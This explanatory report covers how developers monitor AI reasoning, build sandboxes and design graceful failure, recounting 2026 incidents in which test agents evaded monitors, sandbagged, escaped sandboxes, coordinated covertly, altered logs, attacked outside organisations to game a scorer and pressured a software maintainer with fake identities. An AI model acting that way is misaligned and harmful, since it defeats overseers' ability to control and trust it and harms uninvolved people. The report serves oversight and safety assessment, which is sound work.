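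The precaution is also incomplete, because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers alone can still change the written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the problem to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to training on text that other models wrote, both of which can increase a model's control over its own chain of thought.

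### The Astra finding

Until recently, developers could take comfort from how little control models had over their own reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reported that the researchers tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as avoiding certain words or reasoning only in lower-case letters. The models mostly failed to follow these instructions, so they would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of their reasoning.

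On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the company thought the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

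Before the release, AISI had measured two of the underlying abilities, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Astra followed an instruction about its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, against 48 per cent for Sol, though its control weakened over longer stretches. AISI also measured how hard a competition maths problem each model could solve half the time without written reasoning, with difficulty expressed as working time. This rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra, so Astra can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

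AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It also warned that the maths figure might be too high because Astra's training data could have included similar problems. An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be about double Sol's result, although the comparison is rough because the tests differed.

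OpenAI had to instruct Astra to misbehave in most of these tests, and in its own evaluations Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. But Astra showed signs of evasion even when it wasn't told to evade. When the researchers ordered a forbidden action and only mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every case in that test. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that, across OpenAI's tests as a whole, Astra's monitorability with full context was also significantly lower than Sol's for most output lengths.

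OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this on the day the product went on sale. But the finding weakens the company's claim that Astra is better behaved, because the evidence for that claim is partly that monitors saw little bad behaviour. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring.

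Some of the decline comes with greater ability, and some comes from developers' design choices. In its November study, OpenAI found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which data pass through some layers repeatedly before the model produces the next token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

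Developers can also keep reasoning readable by using a smaller model that writes at length. Such a model is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but it needs more computing power, according to an account of OpenAI's research in Inc. Russia. In some trials, according to the same account, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so such control is an indirect sign of risk.

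OpenAI nevertheless expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In December AISI reported that, in its own tests, several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit models before release and investigate incidents afterwards may also change.

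### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research aims to understand a model from its internal computations. It does not depend on what the model writes, so it is the obvious alternative as written reasoning becomes less informative.

The simplest tool is a probe. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe for deception, for example, researchers record the activations from examples in which the model is deceptive and examples in which it is honest. They then find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. The probe flags new text when the sum passes a chosen threshold. This takes far less computation than running the model, so a developer can apply it to all the text the model processes.

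A probe detects whatever distinguished the two sets of examples, which may not be what the researchers had in mind. If the deceptive examples were all about money, the probe may be detecting talk of money. It may also miss kinds of deception that the examples did not include, and it can stop working when further training changes the model. Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, for example by suppressing the pattern they believe represents deception. If the model then becomes honest, the pattern probably helps cause the deception. More ambitious work tries to break the activations down into recognisable concepts and trace how they combine to produce an answer, but an explanation of one answer may not apply to another.

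OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a past incident in which its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into another company's systems. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested all the layers together on an incident it already knew about, so the result does not show that the probes alone would have worked.

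Neither route gives developers as much understanding as the IEEE committee wanted. Both routes can help catch some failures as they happen, so a reviewer should treat them as fail-safes.

### What a false-alarm rate does to a monitor

A monitor that scores well can still be hard to use, because real problems are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other traces, where each trace is the record of one task. If 10 traces out of 100,000 show a real problem, the monitor will flag about 9 of them, along with about 1,000 traces that have no problem.

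| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No problem | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 98,991 | 100,000 |

The monitor raises about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real, or roughly one in 112. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 250 hours, more than six working weeks. Reviewers who have dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too.

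A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another monitor with the same error rates but independent errors reads only the flagged traces, it passes on about 8 real problems and 10 false alarms, which one person can review in a morning. If both monitors are models from the same family and are wrong about the same traces, most of the benefit disappears.

The catch rate is also the less certain of the two figures. A developer can estimate false alarms by checking a sample of what the monitor flagged. The developer needs known violations to estimate what the monitor missed, and will have staged most of them.

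### What an assessor should ask to see

Someone judging a developer's claim of transparency should ask for evidence of these things:

- The full chain of thought for traces that the assessor picks, from real use as well as from tests. Summaries are a poor substitute. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.
- What each automated grader could see during training, and whether alarms from monitors influenced the training in any other way.
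- The monitors' catch rates and false-alarm rates, with the number of cases behind them, for reasoning alone, actions alone and both together. At least one monitor should come from a different family of models.
- How much the model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, compared with the developer's previous model.
- For each probe, the examples that the researchers built it from, its results on examples of a different kind, and the date when they last checked it on the current version of the model.
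- The number of alarms in a recent month, who reviewed them, how long that took and what the developer did about the real ones.

If the developer cites IEEE 7001, the assessor should also ask which level the developer claims for each group and what evidence supports each level.

Some answers from a developer suggest that its transparency is only nominal. The developer may present a model's after-the-fact explanation of an action as the actual reason for it. It may report how many violations its monitor caught in tests but have no figure for false alarms in ordinary use, which probably means that nobody is reviewing the alarms. It may describe tests of an earlier model, although monitorability can fall sharply from one model to the next, as it did between Sol and Astra. Or it may store every chain of thought but be unable to name a single decision, such as delaying a release, that changed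 because of something a reader found there.

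## Building and testing in a sandbox

A monitor may raise the alarm only after an agent has done harm, so developers also limit what an agent can access while they train and test it. They do this with a sandbox, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one) or something lighter, with rules about which other machines it may contact.

A sandbox must prevent the system from connecting to the internet or to the developer's other computers. It must also prevent outsiders from gaining access, because they might steal the model or interfere with the test. Finally, it must produce a trustworthy record, since a test is of little use if the system could have altered the results.

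Airgapping the test computers, or disconnecting them from every outside network, accomplishes much of the first two jobs. But Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that it does nothing for the third. A system on a disconnected machine might still tamper with the test, switch off a monitor, or make hardware changes that outlast the test.

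### The 2017 guidelines

The guidelines are an early statement of what building a sandbox for highly capable AI involves, and one of their authors, Yampolskiy, also sat on the IEEE's AGI committee. The paper divides the task into seven problems:

- working out what the system might try to do and what it would be capable of;
- balancing security against convenience for the researchers;
- choosing the isolation tools;
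- deciding what the system must not learn, such as details of its container or its researchers;
- allowing for human mistakes, trickery and disloyal staff;
- setting tripwires;
- keeping the whole secure when one part fails, which the paper calls graceful degradation.

Babcock and his co-authors also described three levels of containment, according to how much each one hampers research.

| Level | Cost to the research | Examples |
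|---|---|---|
| Light | Small enough that a team will accept it without expecting trouble | Virtual machines, firewalls, ordinary software sandboxes |
| Medium | Modest, with costs staying within the same order of magnitude | Live outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware, no memory of the researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Very high | Output limited to a few yes-or-no answers, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

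They expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. But they doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years, so they recommended combining different kinds of tools so that a flaw in one would not compromise the others. By their definitions, most of the sandboxes that failed in 2026 were light.

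### The failures of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. On 8 July agents in these tests began to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

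OpenAI concluded in its August technical report on the incident that the agents had been trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated independently and found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). On either account, the agents attacked a real company to get a better score.

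The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Many runs also used the same credential to access the service. The sandbox therefore did not block indirect routes to the internet or properly separate the runs from each other. OpenAI could not have patched the flaws that the agents exploited in the service, because nobody knew about them, but it could have removed the indirect route.

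OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environments had left the connection open. Claude had been told in the prompt that there was no connection, and the prompt didn't limit where it could look. Nobody had checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

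Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that view. The models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real. The company still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

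Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, lists an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some testing and training while they made repairs, and much of the detail in the six steps below comes from their new rules.

### Step 1: state what must not be reachable

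The developer starts with a list of what the system must never touch. For an agent in a hacking test, the list might include the internet, the company's other systems, the files that contain the model, the grading program and all other runs. The list has to cover indirect routes. If the agent can reach a service that can reach the internet, the developer should assume that the agent can reach the internet too.

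In AISI's sandboxing protocol, a developer decides separately which tools the model may use, how firmly to isolate it from the computer it runs on, and what it may contact over a network. A model that only answers questions may need few restrictions in any of these areas, while an agent that runs its own code needs at least firm isolation and strict limits on network access.

The prompt should also include the relevant limits. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks. If a claim turns out to be false, as it did in Anthropic's own tests, the model has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

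This step makes the test less realistic. Criminals don't accept such limits, so a test that imposes them may understate what the model could do when a criminal uses it. A prompt full of boundaries may also make the test easier for the model to detect.

### Step 2: grant only the access that the task needs

Security engineers call this least privilege. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists it first among ten principles for managing agents. Anthropic now runs hacking tests without internet access by default. The only connection out of the sandbox goes to the model, and the keys to that connection stay outside the sandbox.

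Least privilege also means limiting an agent's power to change its sandbox. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained enough control of its cloud systems to create connections that may have exposed part of its test infrastructure to internet traffic. This might have let outsiders in, which a sandbox is also supposed to prevent. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a run from altering its own network boundaries.

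Restricting an agent's access is inconvenient because somebody has to supply in advance every file and program that the agent would otherwise download. An agent with too little access may also face an impossible task and start looking for a way around it. In OpenAI's test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another without permission. The developer therefore has to check that each task can be solved with the access it has granted, which takes skilled work.

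### Step 3: separate the agents from one another

OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but according to the METR and Redwood figures that Perez gives, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up, and 700 joined the attack. An agent that had found a password or a useful tool could share it with the others, so the sandbox in effect had to contain all of them at once.

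Any place where one run can write and another can read will serve as a channel between them. A developer can close these channels by giving each run its own credentials and copies of services, and wiping everything when the run ends. This is slower and more expensive than letting thousands of runs share one service, which is why developers share services.

Keeping agents apart also makes tests less realistic. Companies sell agents that work in teams, and a developer can't learn how agents cooperate by always isolating them. A test of teamwork needs an official channel that the developer controls and records. Bengio and colleagues consider the methods for systems of many agents less mature than those for some of their other principles, so a reviewer should not expect a standard solution.

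### Step 4: test the isolation before the run

Anthropic's failure was basic, since checking for an internet connection before each test would probably have found the open one. The company now requires that check before every hacking test. It also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the exercise closely, there is no internet access, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox.

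Asking a capable model to try to escape a sandbox may reveal mistakes that ordinary checks miss, because those checks look for the mistakes people expect. This is slow, since Anthropic recommends long attempts before a test that will run thousands of times. It is also somewhat dangerous, because the model is practising how to escape.

If a model doesn't escape the sandbox during a test, that shows only that this model did not find a way out with this much effort. The result also becomes outdated as the environment changes. OpenAI warns that a few unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, and it is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test its research environments.

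### Step 5: keep the log outside the system's reach

During a run, the sandbox should continuously send its record to a machine that the system can't write to. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

A good record includes network traffic as well as what the model wrote, because a traffic log shows which addresses a machine contacted, however the model described its actions. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the incident involving its Mythos 5 model because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

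Storing these records costs money, and reading them is even more expensive. Anthropic's first search missed some runs, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, though Claude may have some of the same blind spots as the models it was checking.

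The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic learned of it in August. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything themselves. The company was able to find out what had happened from a complete log, but nobody read the log in time to stop the attacks.

### Step 6: set the conditions for halting

On 27 June, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

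According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

Under its new rule, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. They now need a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop as they did in June. Anthropic has gone further with a monitor for its own tests that blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

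If an alarm halts the run, a false alarm can spoil a valid test, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Halting may also bias the results of a hacking test, because the test measures resourcefulness and the most resourceful runs are the most likely to set off an alarm. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might disable a tripwire that seemed to raise false alarms.

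Halting a model during training can also teach it to evade the monitor, much as grading its written reasoning can. Anthropic modified the version of the monitor it uses in training to reduce this incentive.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a simulated network to attack and deliberately left the internet connection on, which let the agents download tools and made the conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

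| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring the test itself might have avoided most of that three-day delay.

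These runs show that an agent can act against real people without anyone telling it to. They provide very little evidence about how well sandboxes contain agents, because the agents used a connection that AISI had given them and none tried to break out of its virtual machine.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, against 3 per cent for Sol. The 21 per cent is a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do with its filters on and clear instructions. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online, so the nine runs are not independent. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

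Anthropic later replayed the incident from a fixed point in the record. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. This comparison is fairer because every model faced the same situation, but it covers only that situation.

AISI also found that Mythos 5 often carried on after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test. OpenAI had better results in preliminary experiments, where the standing instructions and software from its commercial products reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Instructions evidently work much better on some models than on others, so developers should use them in addition to network limits. AISI has reached a similar conclusion and will now require a justification each time it grants internet access.

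### How small risks add up

Developers run the same tests thousands of times, so a small chance of a breach in each run can become a large chance overall. If each run has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach, the probability that 10,000 runs all stay contained is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 63 per cent. In general, for *n* independent runs that each have a chance *p* of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

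The assumed figure is plausible. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have a 35 per cent chance of including at least one such case. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs were repeats of the same test.

For the chance of any breach in 10,000 runs to be 1 per cent, the chance per run must be about 1 in a million. It is hard to prove this with trial runs. By a standard statistical rule, a developer who sees no breach in *n* runs can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about three million runs without a breach.

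Layering barriers is a more practical way to reach such numbers. If two independent barriers each fail once in 10,000 runs, both fail together once in 100 million, and the chance of a breach in 10,000 runs falls to 0.01 per cent. But if one stolen credential opens both barriers, the second adds almost no protection.

The calculation also assumes that agents learn nothing from other runs. When agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did, those in later runs start out closer to escaping the sandbox, and the chance of escape per run rises as the test goes on.

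### Whether a sandbox can hold a very capable system

Some writers think that efforts to confine AI in a sandbox must eventually fail. Babcock and colleagues cited Ray Kurzweil's view that nobody can control intelligence, and novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge's view that confinement is impractical in the long run. One technical argument is that a sandbox is made largely of software, software has flaws, and a sufficiently capable system will find flaws that its builders missed.

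A persuasive system might also talk someone into letting it out of the sandbox, since a person has to read its output for running it to be useful. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this informally, with a person playing the AI, and the results suggested that human gatekeepers are a weak point.

The breach at Hugging Face supports the technical argument, because OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about even though they were far from superintelligent. The other cases support it much less, because Anthropic's partner had left a connection open and AISI had provided one. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Most of the failures of 2026 therefore involved careless sandboxes, and we can't infer from them how well a careful one could contain an AI.

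Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes a question that the computer scientist Stuart Russell put to AI developers in November 2026: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" A sandbox does not answer that question. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agreed that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted to use it to test systems while researchers worked on more lasting kinds of safety, such as corrigibility. The IEEE committee likewise treated it as a fail-safe. On this view, a sandbox only has to contain the systems that developers are building now, for the length of a test.

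This is a good reply, but the developers did not use their sandboxes that way in 2026. They had deliberately switched off other safeguards, which left the sandbox as the main protection. The models' own restraint was not a reliable backup. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most replays of that run it kept attacking.

A developer that relies on the fail-safe argument should therefore use heavier containment as its models become more capable and as it switches off more of the other safeguards. For hacking tests of the strongest models, that probably means at least the medium level of 2017, with live supervision that the developer has tested in drills. If the developer can't afford a sandbox it trusts for a particular test, it can run the test with the filters on, though it will learn less about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

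## Making a system fail gracefully

A system fails gracefully when it switches itself to a known-safe mode in a situation it can't handle. A sandbox, by contrast, limits what the system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Bengio and colleagues cover stops ordered by a person under a separate principle, interruptibility.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old files from a server, and the agent finds a folder it can't identify. It could stop the whole job, delete only the files it is sure about, or ask the server's owner. Any of these may be graceful, depending on how urgent the job is and whether anyone is there to answer. Deleting the folder on a guess is not graceful, even if the guess turns out to be right.

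Engineers who build vehicles and factories already have terms for some kinds of graceful failure. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) calls a system fail-safe if it moves to a predefined safe state when something fails, and fail-degraded if it keeps working with reduced function. A fail-degraded self-driving car might slow down and drive to a safer place after its main navigation fails. A fail-operational system keeps working fully, usually because it has spares, such as extra sensors. Spares help less with a language model, because a second copy would probably misread the same instruction in the same way.

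Handing control to a person is safe only if the person can take over in time. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines levels of autonomy largely by what the operator must be ready to do. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away but must step in when the system asks. Under high autonomy, the operator can leave the system alone in certain circumstances. A company that runs an agent overnight is treating it as highly autonomous. The agent can't rely only on asking a person for help, because that person is asleep. It also needs a safe way to wait until morning.

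### What IEEE 7009 asks for

IEEE 7009-2024 is the IEEE's standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. According to IEEE (2024), the Standards Board authorised the project on 15 June 2017 and approved the text on 20 May 2024, and the IEEE published it on 5 July. The working group had planned to submit the finished text in October 2019.

The standard sets out methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and it is written for users and regulators as well as developers. Wallace, the working group's chair, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind the standard. The text is 45 pages long and free to read.

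In the document that authorised the project, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), IEEE promised procedures for testing and certifying how well a system fails "on a scale from weak to strong". The scope statement for the finished standard (IEEE, 2024) does not mention them. An assessor should therefore not expect a score like those of IEEE 7001, and should ask which requirements the developer claims to meet and what evidence it has for each.

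According to the 2017 document, the IEEE wanted a standard because systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm people, so developers and operators need clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely. This reasoning assumes that stopping is safer than continuing, which is true of many machines but not of the aeroplane in Emil Vlad's comment on the AGI committee's draft. A follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, has been under way since November 2024 and covers how to intervene when a system in use behaves anomalously.

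### Machines with an obvious safe state

A workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, defines passive safety as staying safe by doing nothing. An electric saw has this property, so cutting its power is nearly always the right response to a fault. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) applies similar logic to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where a fail-safe system can end a hazardous operation by withdrawing its permit to run.

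A moving machine can cause harm on the way to its safe state. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. If something fails, it retraces its path and lands. On the way, it could hit the mine's walls or equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or explosion. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a car's fail-safe manoeuvre might provoke a collision. One remedy in that review is to check continually that the vehicle still has a safe route to a safe state.

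The same check makes sense for software agents. Suppose an agent moves customer records from one database to another, deleting each record from the old one as it goes. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete. If it instead copies everything first, compares the two databases and deletes only at the end, it can stop at almost any moment without losing any records.

Developers of general-purpose AI often can't say in advance what the safe state is. An agent may both pay invoices and edit contracts, and a safe stopping point for one job doesn't apply to the other. Refusing to act isn't always safe either. If someone asks a chatbot what to do about an overdose, a bare refusal may do harm, and a graceful reply at least directs the person to emergency help.

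Farrell and colleagues observe that many autonomous systems in use are reliable only within a stated set of conditions, called their operational design domain. The maker of a mine drone can specify these conditions, but the developer of a chatbot that accepts any request has hardly any to specify. A business that builds a narrow service on the chatbot can still set its own.

Faults in general-purpose AI are also harder to notice. A simple circuit can detect that a drone has lost its signal, but a language model given a task beyond its ability has no broken part and writes as fluently as usual. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

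### Listing the conditions and choosing a mode

The practical work starts with a list of hazardous conditions for one particular use. The mine drone's engineers analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and looked for dependent failures, in which the same cause can defeat both a system and its safeguard. For an agent that maintains a company's databases, part of the list might look like this:

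| Condition | How the software detects it | Safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Two databases match the name in the instruction | A search returns more than one match | Change neither and ask |
| A command keeps failing | A counter reaches three failed attempts | Stop and report the error |
| The backup service is down | A routine check gets no reply | Carry on with work that only reads data |
| Nobody answers the agent's question | A timer runs out | Stay paused |
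| The request is unlike the agent's usual work | A detector for unfamiliar inputs raises a flag | Decline and explain why |

Ordinary software can detect most of these conditions without relying on the model. This keeps the check from failing along with the model, since whatever causes the model to misinterpret its task may also prevent it from detecting the error.

The counter for failed commands is needed because software commonly retries after an error, often without reporting it. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that silently retries will pay twice. The developer should allow automatic retries only for steps that have the same effect however often they run, and should list every retry in the report that a person reads.

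### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To build a detector, a developer can record a model's activations on a large sample of ordinary requests and then measure how far the activations for a new request lie from them. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the software switches to the safe mode. A threshold that is too low will make the agent keep declining ordinary work, while one that is too high will let strange requests through. The developer can also have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

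Both methods can miss a question that looks ordinary but has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The question is a familiar kind, and a model that assumes a typical weight could give the same unfounded answer ten times in a row. A model that fails gracefully would ask what the dog weighs.

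### Whether models decline when they should

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption or asking for a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it in 20 language models with 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. Some of these had false premises or were about events after the model's training. The researchers made others by removing necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. They also included answerable questions, because a model that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score.

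The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference to average abstention across versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the versions without this training, and it fell even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a confident final answer.

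The way developers reward models probably explains part of this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point in training, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model family after successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, which is consistent with this explanation.

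*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, developers may be able to draw out an ability that the models already have. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question, also increased abstention in AbstentionBench, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it fixed the underlying weakness.

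The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures can't show how often a model of late 2026 abstains. Another language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample. That sample came from two models without special training in reasoning, so the judge may have been less accurate on the reasoning models. The results do show that better scores on ordinary tests don't guarantee good abstention results, so it is still worth asking a developer for abstention results on its current model.

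Testing only an agent's answers misses the mistakes it makes when it acts. Mythos 5 persisted against real people in AISI's hacking tests, but the usual filters were off, so this is only weak evidence about how often an agent doing office work would stop before deleting something. A developer can measure that directly by giving the agent tasks in which a destructive step looks useful and counting how often it asks first.

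### When to act and when to ask

Suppose an agent's action is worth 10 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it causes an irreversible error, and asking a person first subtracts 1 for time and delay. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. If it asks, and the person stops every wrong action, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 1. Acting without asking is better only if 1,000*p* is less than 1, so *p* must be below 0.1 per cent.

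| Chance of error | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.90 | 9.00 |
| 0.1% | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| 1% | −0.10 | 8.90 |
| 5% | −40.50 | 8.50 |

The company would do slightly better with no agent for this job than with one that is right 99 per cent of the time but never asks. The value of success cancels out when comparing asking with not asking, so a task's importance does not justify skipping the question unless it also increases the loss from delay. In general, the agent should ask when the chance of error is greater than the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error.

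The agent also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. By the same statistical rule that applies to sandbox breaches, a developer would need about 3,000 similar actions without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. Few developers will have that record for a rare and destructive action, so the sensible default is for the agent to ask first.

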